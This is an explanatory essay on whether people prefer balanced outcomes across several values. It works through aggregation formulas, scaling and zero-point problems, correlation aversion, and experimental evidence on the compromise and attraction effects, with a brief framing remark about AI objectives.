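# Do people prefer balanced outcomes across values? The evidence and its use in AI objectives

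## What it means to prefer balance

A government may weigh health against income, and a person with two job offers may weigh pay against free time. Someone who prefers balance chooses a moderate amount of each good thing over a lot of one and little of another. Economists, psychologists and decision analysts have looked for this preference in choices between products, in gambles over money and health, in moral dilemmas and in surveys of life satisfaction. The results could mean that people really value balance, or that they are biased towards whatever option looks moderate. The difference matters to anyone who has to combine several values into one score, including designers of AI systems who want an objective under which gains on a neglected value count for more.

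Suppose the person choosing between the job offers scores each one out of 100 on pay and on free time. Job A gets 60 for pay and 60 for free time. Job B gets 95 for pay and 35 for free time. Pay and free time are the value dimensions, the things that matter in judging the outcome (researchers who study consumer products call them "attributes"). Job A is a balanced option because it does moderately well on every dimension, and job B is a lopsided one. Job B has ten more points in total, so a person who takes job A accepts a lower total score. At least five different properties of the person or the situation could explain that choice.

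### Five properties with one name

The simplest reason is that each extra point of pay matters less the more pay one already has. This is diminishing value on one dimension, and it applies to pay and free time separately. If a person judges a job by adding a value for its pay to a value for its free time, and each value rises more and more slowly, the person will lean towards even combinations. The strength of this lean depends on how quickly the increases shrink, and it can easily be too weak to make them take job A.

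Convex indifference curves are different from diminishing value. An indifference curve joins all the combinations that a person finds equally good, and the curves are convex when a mixture of two equally good combinations is at least as good as either. For example, someone with convex curves who is indifferent between (95, 35) and (35, 95) will find the midpoint (65, 65) at least as good as both. Convexity requires only a ranking of combinations, while diminishing value requires putting numbers on how good they are. A person's curves can therefore be convex even if value doesn't diminish. If a person's value for a combination is x²y², each extra unit of x adds more than the last, and the same is true of y. But x²y² puts combinations in the same order as xy, so it has the same convex indifference curves.

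Complementarity means that the worth of one thing depends on having another, as free time is more useful to someone with money to spend in it. A well-known example is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to score countries on life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 UNDP stopped averaging the three scores and began taking their geometric mean (multiply the three, then take the cube root). UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) still give that formula. *On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2018) defends the change as a preference for "balanced development". For a given average, a country's index now falls as its three scores move apart, which lowers the index of a state that is rich in natural resources but poor in health care and schools.

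The economist Sudhir Anand objected that an extra year of life expectancy now adds more to the index of a rich, well-schooled country than to that of a poor one. Fleurbaey agrees that it does but does not see this as a flaw, because anyone would rather live the extra year with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's. In his view, the case for saving lives in Zimbabwe first has to come from a separate judgement that worse-off countries have priority. That seems right, but it means that a rule that rewards balance within each country can steer help towards countries that are already doing well if someone simply adds up the results.

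Correlation aversion is a preference for an even chance of one good or the other over an even chance of both or neither, so it only shows up when outcomes are uncertain. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, brought the idea into economics as a kind of risk aversion that requires more than one attribute. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, state it in terms of losses: a correlation-averse person would rather face an even chance of losing some wealth or some health than an even chance of losing both or neither. They decline to call this rational or irrational. Money may be worth less to someone too ill to enjoy it, or worth more because it buys care. Ordinary risk aversion, a preference for spreading out two losses of the same thing, is a separate trait. Attema, l'Haridon and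 van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, measured the two separately and found correlation aversion for gains and the opposite preference for losses.

Menu dependence means that a person's preference between two options changes with the other options available. Suppose a third offer arrives that scores 100 for pay and 10 for free time. Job B is now the middle one of three, and it may gain on job A for that reason alone, even if the person's feelings about pay and free time haven't changed. Researchers call this the compromise effect. Here it favours the lopsided job, so the middle option on a menu is not always the balanced one.

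### A family of rules

An aggregation rule is a formula that turns scores on several dimensions into one overall score. Many of the rules in use belong to a single family:

V = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + … + wₙxₙ^r)^(1/r)

Each x is the score on one dimension, each w is that dimension's weight, and the weights add up to one. The exponent r determines how far a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) uses the family to organise several dozen published indices of well-being and poverty, most of which set r at 1. When r is 1, V is a weighted sum. As r approaches 0, V approaches the weighted geometric mean, in which scores multiply. As r approaches minus infinity, V approaches the lowest score.

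With equal weights, the geometric mean ranks options in the same order as the product of their scores. This is called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to the bargaining problem is the deal that maximises the product of two parties' gains. Because it multiplies scores instead of adding them, one very low score greatly reduces the result.

For every r up to 1, the rule is concave, so a mixture of two equally good outcomes is at least as good as either. When r is below 1, gains on a dimension also count for less as its level rises. Decancq and Lugo describe this as a preference for a more equal set of scores. Even so, job A does not always score higher when r is below 1. The table gives V for both jobs with equal weights; its two right-hand columns score free time out of 400 instead of 100.

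| Rule | Job A (60, 60) | Job B (95, 35) | Job A (60, 240) | Job B (95, 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, as an average (r = 1) | 60 | 65 | 150 | 117.5 |
| Sum of square roots (r = ½) | 60 | 61.3 | 135 | 116.4 |
| Product, as a geometric mean (r → 0) | 60 | 57.7 | 120 | 115.3 |
| Minimum (r → −∞) | 60 | 35 | 60 | 95 |

On the original scale, job B has the higher sum. It also has the higher sum of square roots (15.66 against 15.49 for job A), even though the square-root rule is strictly concave, with diminishing value on both dimensions and convex indifference curves. Job A, the more balanced job, scores higher only under the product (3,600 against 3,325) and the minimum.

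This is because a concave rule favours balance, but not always enough to justify the loss needed to achieve it. Moving from job B to job A gives up 35 points of pay for 25 points of free time, or 1.4 points of pay per point of free time. With equal weights, a person following one of these rules would give up at most (pay ÷ free time)^(1−r) points of pay for each small extra point of free time. Under the square-root rule, this rate is 1.65 at job B but falls towards 1 as the two scores draw level. It averages about 1.3 over the whole move, which is below the 1.4 required, so the person stays with job B. Under the product, the rate starts at 2.7 and averages about 1.65, so the person takes job A. The two jobs are equally good at r ≈ 0.32, and anyone with a larger exponent takes job B.

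Convexity guarantees that a person who treats the two dimensions alike will find (65, 65) at least as good as (95, 35). It doesn't determine how they will compare (95, 35) with (60, 60), which has fewer points in total. So people can have concave preferences without choosing the balanced option. Choosing it takes a good deal more curvature than concavity alone requires, and how much more depends on the options.

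### Units and zero points

Suppose the person now scores free time out of 400, though neither the jobs nor the person has changed. Job A becomes (60, 240) and job B becomes (95, 140). Under the square-root rule, job A now wins instead of job B. Under the minimum, job B now wins instead of job A, because the lowest score is job A's 60 for pay. The ranking by plain sum also reverses. Only the ranking by product stays the same, because multiplying one scale by four multiplies every product by four.

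On the new scale, job A also no longer looks balanced, and job B is the more even of the two. Before we can say that a person chose the balanced option, we have to decide what a score of 60 for pay and a score of 60 for free time have in common. That decision may be a harmless convention when comparing two consumer ratings out of 100, but for health and freedom it is a substantive judgement that cannot be derived from the choice data.

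The same thing happens with real measurements. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, takes Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The simple average falls from 258 to 255, so the environment seems to have improved. But a kiloton of phosphorus does about as much damage as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so one could equally state the phosphorus load in nitrogen equivalents, as 3,060 and 3,100. Then the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650, and the environment seems to have got worse. The geometric mean falls in both cases. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, give both this robustness to rescaling and the penalty on unequal scores as reasons for index builders to prefer the geometric mean.

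Changing the weights can undo a change of scale. If free time now runs to 400, a person adding up scores can cut its weight to a quarter and get the old ranking back, and a suitable change of weights also works for any other finite exponent. The problem is therefore less one of preference than of inferring preferences from numbers. Decancq and Lugo show that the rate of exchange between two dimensions depends jointly on the weights, the scaling of the scores and the exponent, so equal weights are no more neutral than any others. They mention an analysis of the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas in which, depending on the weights, 134 different cities could come first and 150 could come last, including 59 that could do either.

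Scaling can also introduce curvature. The old Human Development Index was a plain average, with r = 1, but it used the logarithm of income. The rate of exchange between income and life expectancy therefore varied with income, although the exponent alone would suggest a constant rate. Decancq and Lugo calculate that an extra year of life expectancy was worth nearly 7,000 dollars of income per head in Belgium and about 300 in Côte d'Ivoire.

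Changing the units doesn't affect which job has the higher product, but moving the zero point can. If the free-time scale started from a lower floor, so that both jobs gained ten points on their original scores out of 100, job A's product would be 60 × 70, or 4,200, and job B's would be 95 × 45, or 4,275, so job B would win. In Nash's bargaining problem, zero is what each party gets if talks fail, but there is no equivalent for health or fairness in general.

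Fleurbaey takes this objection seriously because Anand had raised it against the new index. He proposes that a score of zero should mark a level so catastrophic that performance on the other dimensions no longer matters. Such a level is easy to picture for length of life, but for schooling he suggests a negative number of years, because people who never went to school still learn from their families and can have rich lives. His answer is sensible, though it shows how much judgement goes into setting the zero before any scores are multiplied.

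### The same curves and opposite attitudes to risk

The options so far had certain outcomes. Now suppose a person faces two gambles over two goods. One gives an even chance of (10, 10) or (2, 2), so both goods turn out well or both turn out badly. The other gives an even chance of (10, 2) or (2, 10), so exactly one turns out well. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

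With utility xy, the both-or-neither gamble gives 100 or 4, an average of 52, while the one-or-the-other gamble always gives 20, so this person prefers the goods to come together. With utility log(xy), both gambles average log 20, so the person is indifferent. With utility −1/(xy), the both-or-neither gamble gives −0.01 or −0.25, an average of −0.13, while the other always gives −0.05, so this person is correlation averse.

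All three people rank riskless options the same way. Since log(xy) and −1/(xy) both rise whenever xy rises, the three utilities share the same indifference curves, and all three people would take job A over job B. No amount of data on riskless choices could therefore distinguish the three utilities.

Eeckhoudt and colleagues show that, under expected utility, a person is correlation averse exactly when the extra utility from a bit more of one good never rises with the amount of the other, that is, when the cross-derivative of utility is zero or negative everywhere. To see why, suppose a given loss of wealth hurts at least as much in poor health as in good health. Then moving that loss from the poor-health outcome of an even gamble to the good-health outcome cannot make the gamble worse, and it leaves one loss in each outcome. The cross-derivative is 1 for xy, 0 for log(xy), and −1/(x²y²)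 for −1/(xy).

*Decomposing the Cross Derivatives of a Multiattribute Utility Function into Risk Attitude* (2011) explains the difference by splitting a utility function into a value function, which captures the ranking of sure outcomes, and an attitude to risk over that value. Here all three people have the value function v = log x + log y. The person with utility xy = eᵛ is risk-seeking over value, the one with log(xy) = v is risk-neutral, and the one with −1/(xy) = −e⁻ᵛ is risk-averse. Whenever the value function is additive, correlation aversion and risk aversion over value are the same. Karni makes the related point that two people's attitudes to such risks can be compared only if they rank sure outcomes identically, because otherwise a difference in how they gamble may only reflect a difference in what they like.

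Researchers use "complement" in two senses that can conflict. Fleurbaey says a product rule contains complementarity because low scores reduce the result sharply and high scores only partly make up for them. He treats this as formally the same as aversion to inequality between the components. When Eeckhoudt and colleagues call wealth and health complements, they mean that the person is correlation loving. For someone with utility −1/(xy), the two goods are therefore complements in Fleurbaey's sense and substitutes in theirs. Both usages are valid, but a finding about "complementarity" is of little use until the reader knows which one the researcher meant.

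### Multi-attribute utility theory

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed the standard methods for expressing such preferences as a formula. Keeney's *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (1971) drew on a thesis that Raiffa had supervised. Raiffa and Keeney then circulated a book manuscript, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). The published book, Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, became the usual reference. It is meant to help decision makers who are unsure of their own trade-offs work them out step by step.

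The method starts from conditions that an analyst can check by asking questions. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, sets out two. Preferential independence holds when a person's trade-offs between two attributes do not depend on the levels of the rest. Utility independence holds when their preferences among gambles on one attribute do not depend on the levels of the others. With two attributes, if each is utility independent of the other, the utility function must take the form

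u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Each of u₁ and u₂ runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The constant k₁ is the utility of having the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse case. If the constants sum to 1, the last term is zero and utility is additive. Keeney calls the other cases multiplicative. A similar result covers three or more attributes.

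The constants determine a person's attitude to correlation. If both are 0.7, an even chance of one good or the other is worth 0.7, while an even chance of both or neither is worth 0.5, so the person is correlation averse. If both are 0.3, the first gamble is worth 0.3 and the second is still worth 0.5, so the person is correlation loving. In the additive case with equal constants, both gambles are worth 0.5, which is consistent with Richard's finding that the additive form cannot express correlation aversion.

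The same two people now face a sure choice between a balanced bundle, with half of each good, and a lopsided one, with all of one good and none of the other. If u₁ and u₂ are linear, the correlation-averse person values the balanced bundle at 0.6 and the lopsided one at 0.7, and takes the lopsided one. The correlation-loving person values them at 0.4 and 0.3, and takes the balanced one. So a person can hedge between dimensions in a gamble and still dislike balance when nothing is uncertain. Someone for whom one good is nearly sufficient wants to be sure of getting one, and has little reason to split. Diminishing value on each dimension can override this, but correlation aversion on its own is not evidence of a preference for balanced outcomes.

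In his doctoral work, Keeney applied the method to the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. He questioned her, checked that her preferences about shortages and about blood going out of date met the independence conditions, and derived a utility function that seemed to represent her preferences fairly well. In an earlier study, the psychologists Yntema and Klem fitted a more general formula to twenty US Air Force pilots' judgements of how safe landings would be under different combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They compared the formula's predictions with each pilot's choices over forty pairs of situations and found the match satisfactory.

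These formulas are popular partly because they are convenient. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, explain that people find it very hard to compare options that differ on many attributes at once, so analysts need a formula they can build from answers to simpler questions. Under certainty, the additive form requires that the attributes have no synergy. A product of positive scores also meets this requirement, because taking logarithms turns it into a sum. A good fit for an additive formula therefore does not rule out a preference for balance, which may be reflected in the curvature of the functions for the individual attributes.

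### What different kinds of evidence could reveal

Menu experiments, which add or remove options while two others stay the same, could show whether people still prefer the moderate option when the alternatives change. Experiments in which people divide a budget at many different rates of exchange could show the shape of their indifference curves. Gambles over two dimensions at once could reveal correlation aversion, which choices between certain outcomes cannot. Surveys could show whether people whose lives go about equally well on every dimension report more satisfaction than people with the same total but a wider spread, provided that the scales mean the same thing on each dimension.

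Choices in the budget experiments can be checked for consistency using the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A person who chooses bundle A when bundle B was affordable reveals that A is at least as good as B, and such comparisons can form chains, from A to B to C. The person violates GARP if they also choose the bundle at the end of a chain when the one at the start would have cost strictly less. If this never happens, all the choices could come from one fixed ranking. That ranking need not favour balance, since a person who always spends the whole budget on pay, however much free time they give up, also passes GARP.

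## Experiments on choosing the middle option

Menu experiments test whether people like moderate options by comparing the choices of people who saw different menus. A large share for the middle option on a single menu proves little, because that option may simply be the best of the three.

### Two options, then a third

The experimenter starts with two options that trade off against each other, such as a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. One group of people chooses between these two. Another group from the same pool also has a third option that extends the range, such as an even better and more expensive camera. The second camera is therefore at the top of the range for the first group and in the middle for the second. The experimenter then excludes everyone who chose the third option and calculates the percentage of the rest who chose the middle one. This percentage is the middle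 option's relative share, and the compromise effect is the increase in that share from the first group to the second.

Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, ran this test with three Minolta cameras, using prices, photographs and descriptions from a retail catalogue. In a group of 106 people who saw only the X-370 at $169.99 and the Maxxum 3000i at $239.99, half chose each. Another 115 people could also choose the Maxxum 7000i at $469.99, and 22% of them chose the X-370, 57% the 3000i and 21% the 7000i. Among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the 3000i's share was therefore 72%, up 22 percentage points from the first group. The standard error of this increase was 6.8 points, so the data fit a true effect of about 9 to 35 points.

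Differences in taste can't easily explain the rise. When a better camera is added, some people with fixed preferences will switch to it from the 3000i, and they are likely to be those who care most about quality. If everyone who chose the 7000i would otherwise have chosen the 3000i, the 3000i would have kept 29% against 50% for the X-370, a relative share of 37%. Instead, the X-370 lost more customers than the 3000i did, although it is less similar to the 7000i. Simonson and Tversky use the term "betweenness inequality" for the prediction that the more similar option should lose relatively more, and they treat violations of it as evidence against fixed rankings.

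People might also have learned about the market from the 7000i, for instance that $240 is not much to spend on a camera. To rule this out, Simonson and Tversky repeated the test with people who had all looked at the same five cameras before choosing, and got the same result.

These experiments compare groups, and each participant chose from only one menu. They show that a population's choices depend on the menu, but they can't identify which people the menu influenced or show any one person reversing a choice.

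### The original experiments

Simonson (1989) named the compromise effect in *Choice Based on Reasons*. Simonson gave twelve choices to 372 students in marketing courses at three universities in the American Southeast, and tested the effect with choices among televisions, apartments, calculators, calculator batteries and mouthwash. On average, a product's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option than when it was not. The difference was statistically significant in nine of eleven comparisons, one of them only at the 10% level.

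One of the televisions cost $299 and scored 80 for picture quality, and another cost $350 and scored 85. The $299 model got 23% of choices when it was the cheapest of the three, with the third television at $503, and 48% when it was the middle-priced option, with the third at $146.

The battery experiment is a cleaner test because the added battery was unavailable, so people chose between the same two products each time. One battery lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. When only these two were listed, 57% of people chose the 12-hour battery and 43% chose the 14-hour one. When Simonson also listed an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% chance of corrosion, the 14-hour battery became the middle option and its share rose to 60%. When the unavailable battery was instead a 10-hour one with no risk of corrosion, the 14-hour battery's share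 was 34%.

Students' tastes sometimes mattered more than an option's position. A mouthwash that scored 80 for fresh breath and 60 for killing germs got 47% of choices when it was the middle option. When it was at the end of a set, it got 11% in one case and 52% in another. Simonson also told some of the students that classmates would evaluate their choices. This had significantly strengthened the compromise effect in a pilot study with 147 students, but in the main study the average difference was only 2.6 points, which was not significant.

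Simonson's five calculators ranged from few functions and high reliability to many functions and low reliability, and each student saw three adjacent calculators from this range. Simonson and Tversky used the same design with portable grills, where a larger cooking area means more weight. The table shows the percentage who chose each grill in three groups of 70 to 77 people.

| Grill | Offered the three smallest | Offered the three in between | Offered the three largest |
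|---|---|---|---|
| 160 sq in, 4 lb | 31% | – | – |
| 220 sq in, 7 lb | 40% | 27% | – |
| 280 sq in, 10 lb | 29% | 44% | 26% |
| 340 sq in, 13 lb | – | 29% | 47% |
| 400 sq in, 16 lb | – | – | 26% |

The middle grill was the most popular in every group, although it was a different grill each time. When the 280-square-inch grill was the middle option, 44% of people chose it, but fewer than 30% did when it was the largest or the smallest. If most people had wanted a medium-sized grill, the same grill should have been the most popular whenever it was offered.

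### When people avoid only one end

Many of Simonson and Tversky's other experiments did not find a general pull towards the middle. One used three cassette players: an Emerson at $39.99, a Sony at $64.99 and a top-of-the-range Sony at $149.99. When people chose between the Emerson and the top Sony, they split 51% to 49%. When all three were on offer, the Emerson fell to 9% while the top Sony kept 43%. People avoided the lowest quality but did not avoid the highest price to a similar degree.

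Simonson and Tversky call this pattern "polarization". They found it again with binoculars, personal computers and dental insurance. It also appeared in bets, where people leaned towards a better chance of winning rather than a bigger prize.

Dental insurance is the starkest case. When people chose between a plan that covered 50% of costs for $130 a year and one that covered 90% for $240, 57% chose the cheaper plan. Three other groups could also choose a plan that covered 67%, priced at $165, $180 or $195 depending on the group. This middle plan was the least popular of the three in every group, with 25%, 24% and 12% of choices respectively. Even the group offered it at $165 chose it least, although that was less than 67% cover would cost on a straight line between the other two plans. Adding the middle plan cut the cheapest plan's share to between 28% and 33%, and raised the most expensive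 plan's share from 43% to as much as 55%.

Simonson and Tversky count polarization as a form of extremeness aversion because people still avoid one of the extremes. A report of "extremeness aversion" therefore doesn't always mean that people chose the middle option, let alone that they wanted to balance quality and price. With dental insurance, for example, the plan with the most cover and the highest premium gained the most.

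### How large the effect is

Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha (2016), in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion*, pooled 142 experimental observations and found a robust tendency for people to choose middle options significantly more often than others. The size of this effect varied with the design of the experiment, by up to three times the average.

Researchers measure the effect in three ways: the change in the middle option's share of all choices, the change in its relative share, and the percentage of people who choose it from a set of three. For the cameras, the 3000i gained 7 points of total share and 22 points of relative share, and 57% of people chose it from the set of three. For the cassette players, adding the top Sony reduced the cheaper Sony's total share from 55% to 48% but raised its share relative to the Emerson from 55% to 84%. Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha found that the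 choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about what makes the effect stronger.

Relative share seems the best of the three measures for testing menu dependence. Total share may fall only because the new option attracted some buyers, and a high percentage of people may choose the middle option only because it is a good product.

The 2016 meta-analysis found a weaker effect when the trade-off was between price and quality, which fits the polarization results. The effect was also weaker for nondurable goods and when researchers compared a pair of options with a set of three. It was stronger when the options differed on more dimensions, the attributes were not numerical, the added option was at the high-quality end, or the products were practical. Choices between values such as health and freedom involve many dimensions and rarely come with numbers, so the set of options might matter more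 there than it does for cameras. This extrapolates from consumer products, though, and could easily be wrong.

An earlier analysis by the same team, *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), covered 83 comparisons from 13 studies. It found no significant difference in the size of the effect between undergraduates and other people, or between experiments that showed each person one menu and those that showed each person several. The number of participants made no significant difference either. This is mildly reassuring, though not conclusive with only 13 studies, because small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones when researchers publish only their successes.

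### Longer menus

Many real menus have more than three options. *Seemingly More Extreme*, a later paper on the size of the choice set, reported nine studies with 9,671 participants in total and found that people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets than from smaller ones. The proposed reason is that a larger set is likely to have several options near each end, so none of them looks extreme. For example, a $30 bottle of wine stands out on a list with bottles at $10 and $20, but it seems fairly ordinary if the list also has bottles at $27, $28 and $29.

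The shift appeared in both hypothetical choices and choices with real incentives, and for activities as well as purchases. Its size depended on which options were in the larger set. People may have been avoiding extremes all along, but which options counted as extreme changed with the list. Someone who inferred from the short wine list that customers like to spend about $20 would poorly predict what they would choose from the long one.

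John Gourville and Dilip Soman (2007), in *Extremeness Seeking*, find that people choose or avoid the extremes depending on how the options differ. When each version of a product simply has more of one thing at a higher price, such as a faster processor, people tend to avoid the extremes. When the versions have different features, so that choosing one means giving up a feature that another has, more people choose either the basic version or the fully loaded one as the range grows. Both choices spare them from deciding which features to do without.

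Giving up some freedom for better health is arguably more like trading one feature for another than like paying more for a faster processor. If so, Gourville and Soman's result suggests that people might avoid the middle option in such choices, but the meta-analysis suggests that they prefer it more strongly when there are many dimensions. Experiments on consumer goods can't show which applies to trade-offs between values like freedom and health.

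### Real money and real decisions

Most people in these experiments did not pay for or receive the product they chose. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 134 tests of the compromise effect from 63 articles in leading marketing journals. At least some participants paid for and received their chosen product in only 17 of the tests. Participants could decline to buy in 22 tests, and only two tests took place in a real setting such as a restaurant or a retailer's website.

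Kroll, Müller and Vogt (2010) point out in *Experimental evidence of context-dependent preferences in risk-free settings* that many oddities of hypothetical choice shrink considerably with real payoffs. They had already asked in *Fact or Artifact* (2009) whether the compromise effect occurs when choices have real consequences. The effect does occur in such choices, but it may be smaller than in hypothetical ones. Lang lists two later experiments by Müller and colleagues in which it was weaker when people had to pay, and a 2022 experiment by Guo with no clear difference.

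Lichters, Vogt and colleagues (2016), in *How durable are compromise effects?*, tested the compromise effect under several realistic conditions at once. Participants chose between durable goods from real brands, could examine them first, could decline to buy, and paid for what they chose. The effect still appeared. Müller, in *To Be or Not to Be Price-Conscious*, also found it in two studies designed to resemble a market more closely.

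According to Lang's review, the tendency to choose the middle option is weaker when people can decline to buy, know the product well, or care more about price than quality. Shoppers outside the laboratory often know the product and can decline to buy, so the early experiments with students probably overstate how strong the tendency is in shops.

In a field experiment reported in *The Compromise Effect in Action*, Pinger, Ruhmer-Krell and Schumacher (2016) changed the menu of a specialities restaurant so that different items became the middle ones. Diners ordered an item more often when it was in the middle. They were spending their own money and choosing from a long menu, which makes the result more persuasive than another questionnaire study.

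Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, applied the design to law by describing a killing and asking people to choose a verdict from a list. People were more likely to choose murder over voluntary manslaughter when the list also included an aggravated form of murder than when it included involuntary manslaughter. The facts of the case were the same, so the change is hard to defend as a judgement about guilt. Herne (1997), in *Decoy Alternatives in Policy Choices*, reported compromise effects in choices between public policies.

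These studies matter because their stakes, even if imaginary, are closer to those of moral and political choices. But the verdicts lie on a single scale from lenient to harsh. Picking the middle verdict therefore differs from choosing a policy that gives up some growth for some equality, which may combine moderate amounts of two good things.

### Replication and the attraction effect

Studies have generally found the compromise effect in the same direction across products, research teams and payment conditions, but its size has varied much more. Much of the public argument about whether such effects are real is about a different effect.

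The attraction effect occurs when adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the original two, but not the other, makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) looked for the effect in 19 studies where people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without numbers, and found no evidence of it in any of them. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and some also tasted a watered-down grape drink. The attraction effect would have raised the share of people choosing the normal grape drink, but that share fell from 53% to 39% when the watered-down version was included.

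Frederick and colleagues also compared numbers with pictures. When people chose between televisions whose picture quality was given as a numerical rating, adding an inferior television raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When people saw sample images instead, the target's share fell from 53% to 35%, but a much larger repeat of the version with images found no effect.

The compromise effect doesn't necessarily fail in the same way as the attraction effect, because it doesn't depend on people noticing that one option is worse than another on every count. The 2016 meta-analysis also found that extremeness aversion was stronger when attributes were not numerical. In the studies Lang lists, replacing numbers with graphs strengthened the compromise effect and weakened the attraction effect, while real payment had the opposite effects.

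The two effects are not entirely separate, though. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, cite earlier experiments in which they often occurred together. If experiments repeatedly failed to find one, that would be some reason to doubt the other. In their own study, Hasan and colleagues fixed their methods in advance and found a robust attraction effect with both numbers and graphs, though its strength depended on the format and the order of the options.

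In the largest recent test, *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed till records of 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They inferred which wines were on offer from what other customers had bought in the same shop on the same day. When one of two popular wines was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the alternatives, customers' preference shifted towards it by roughly 1%. This was an attraction effect, and the compromise effect might be larger or smaller in the same shops. But the result shows that a real effect can be much smaller in a supermarket than in a questionnaire, so Simonson's 17.5 points is not a reliable estimate for everyday purchases.

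The compromise effect has also been found outside consumer choice. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, asked people to pick the rectangle with the largest area and found both attraction and compromise effects. Frederick and colleagues later failed to reproduce the attraction result. If the compromise result is sound, it is hard to explain as a preference for balance, because the question had a right answer and people had no reason to value a rectangle for being moderately tall and moderately wide.

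## Explanations of why the middle option gains

A person who scores every option by a fixed concave rule may well choose the middle one, but adding a third option can't change how that person ranks the other two. Suppose three options have these scores on two dimensions: A (10, 50), B (30, 30) and C (50, 10). If the person adds the square roots of the scores, B gets 11.0, while A and C each get 10.2. B ranks first, and it still beats A when C is unavailable, because C's scores don't affect the totals for A and B.

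The camera experiment suggested that a fixed rule can't explain the compromise effect, even if the rule differs from person to person. With convex indifference curves, this can be proved for options on a straight line, such as A, B and C or Simonson's televisions. B is halfway between A and C, so each person finds B at least as good as the worse of those two. Anyone who prefers C to B must therefore find B at least as good as A. Ties aside, everyone who switches to C when it is added had chosen B. B's share relative to A can therefore fall but not rise, whereas the compromise effect is a rise in that share.

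### Contextual concavity

Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan (2004), in *Alternative Models for Capturing the Compromise Effect*, proposed four models in which an option's value depends on the menu. Their contextual concavity model applies a concave function to each option's gain above the worst level on the menu. Leaving out the weights, the value of an option with scores x₁ and x₂ is

V = (x₁ − m₁)^c + (x₂ − m₂)^c

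Here m₁ and m₂ are the menu's lowest scores on each dimension, and c is between 0 and 1. Setting c to ½ gives square roots.

When only A and B are on offer, the lowest scores on the two dimensions are 10 and 30. A is 0 and 20 points above them, B is 20 and 0 points above, and both get √20, or about 4.5. Adding C reduces the lowest score on the second dimension to 10. A is now 0 and 40 points above the lowest scores, which gives it 6.3, while B is 20 points above them on both dimensions, which gives it 8.9.

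| Rule | A (A and B on offer) | B (A and B on offer) | A (all three) | B (all three) | C (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots of the scores | 10.2 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Square roots of the gains above the worst level | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 6.3 |

Adding C lowers the worst level on the second dimension, so A and B each stand 20 points further above it than before. For B these are the first 20 points, which are worth 4.5. A was already 20 points above the worst level, so its next 20 are worth only 1.9. If c were 1, both options would benefit equally and adding C would not affect the choice between them. If c were above 1, A would benefit more, and options at the ends of the range would be favored.

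Although the function is concave, it doesn't represent a taste for balanced outcomes. Suppose we add 40 to every option's score on the second dimension, so A is (10, 90), B is (30, 70) and C is (50, 50). The gains above the worst level are the same as before, so the contextual model still picks B, the middle option. A fixed sum of square roots now picks C, the option with equal scores, by 14.1 to B's 13.8. If the two dimensions share a scale, experimenters could use menus like this one to test whether people prefer the middle option or the one with equal scores.

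In two empirical applications, the models that took account of the menu fitted and predicted choices better than the standard model with fixed values. This is good evidence that the menu matters, but it doesn't show why. In a follow-up, *Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects*, Kivetz and colleagues treat the models as "as-if" descriptions that are neutral about people's mental processes. They also report that contextual concavity and loss aversion are equivalent, both in theory and in their data.

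### Losses that count for more than gains

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Simonson and Tversky extended it to comparisons within a menu, which they illustrated with three video recorders. Each option has advantages and disadvantages relative to its rivals, and the disadvantages count for more. This favors the middle option, which has only moderate disadvantages against either end, while each end has a large disadvantage against the other. *Context-Dependent Preferences* (Tversky and Simonson, 1993) turned this into a model in which an option's value combines a background weighting of the attributes with comparisons against the other options on offer.

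Suppose disadvantages count double. A is 20 points ahead of B on one dimension and 20 behind on the other, for a net score of 20 − 40 = −20. B has the same score against A, so they tie. Adding C changes A's score by 40 − 80 = −40 but B's by only 20 − 40 = −20, so B wins by −40 to −60. This simplified version has no curvature, but it produces the same tie and the same win for B as contextual concavity.

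Someone who will keep noticing what they gave up may be happier with the middle option, so choosing it isn't necessarily a mistake. But if they will never think about the rejected options again, they have given up something they wanted in order to avoid a comparison that no longer matters.

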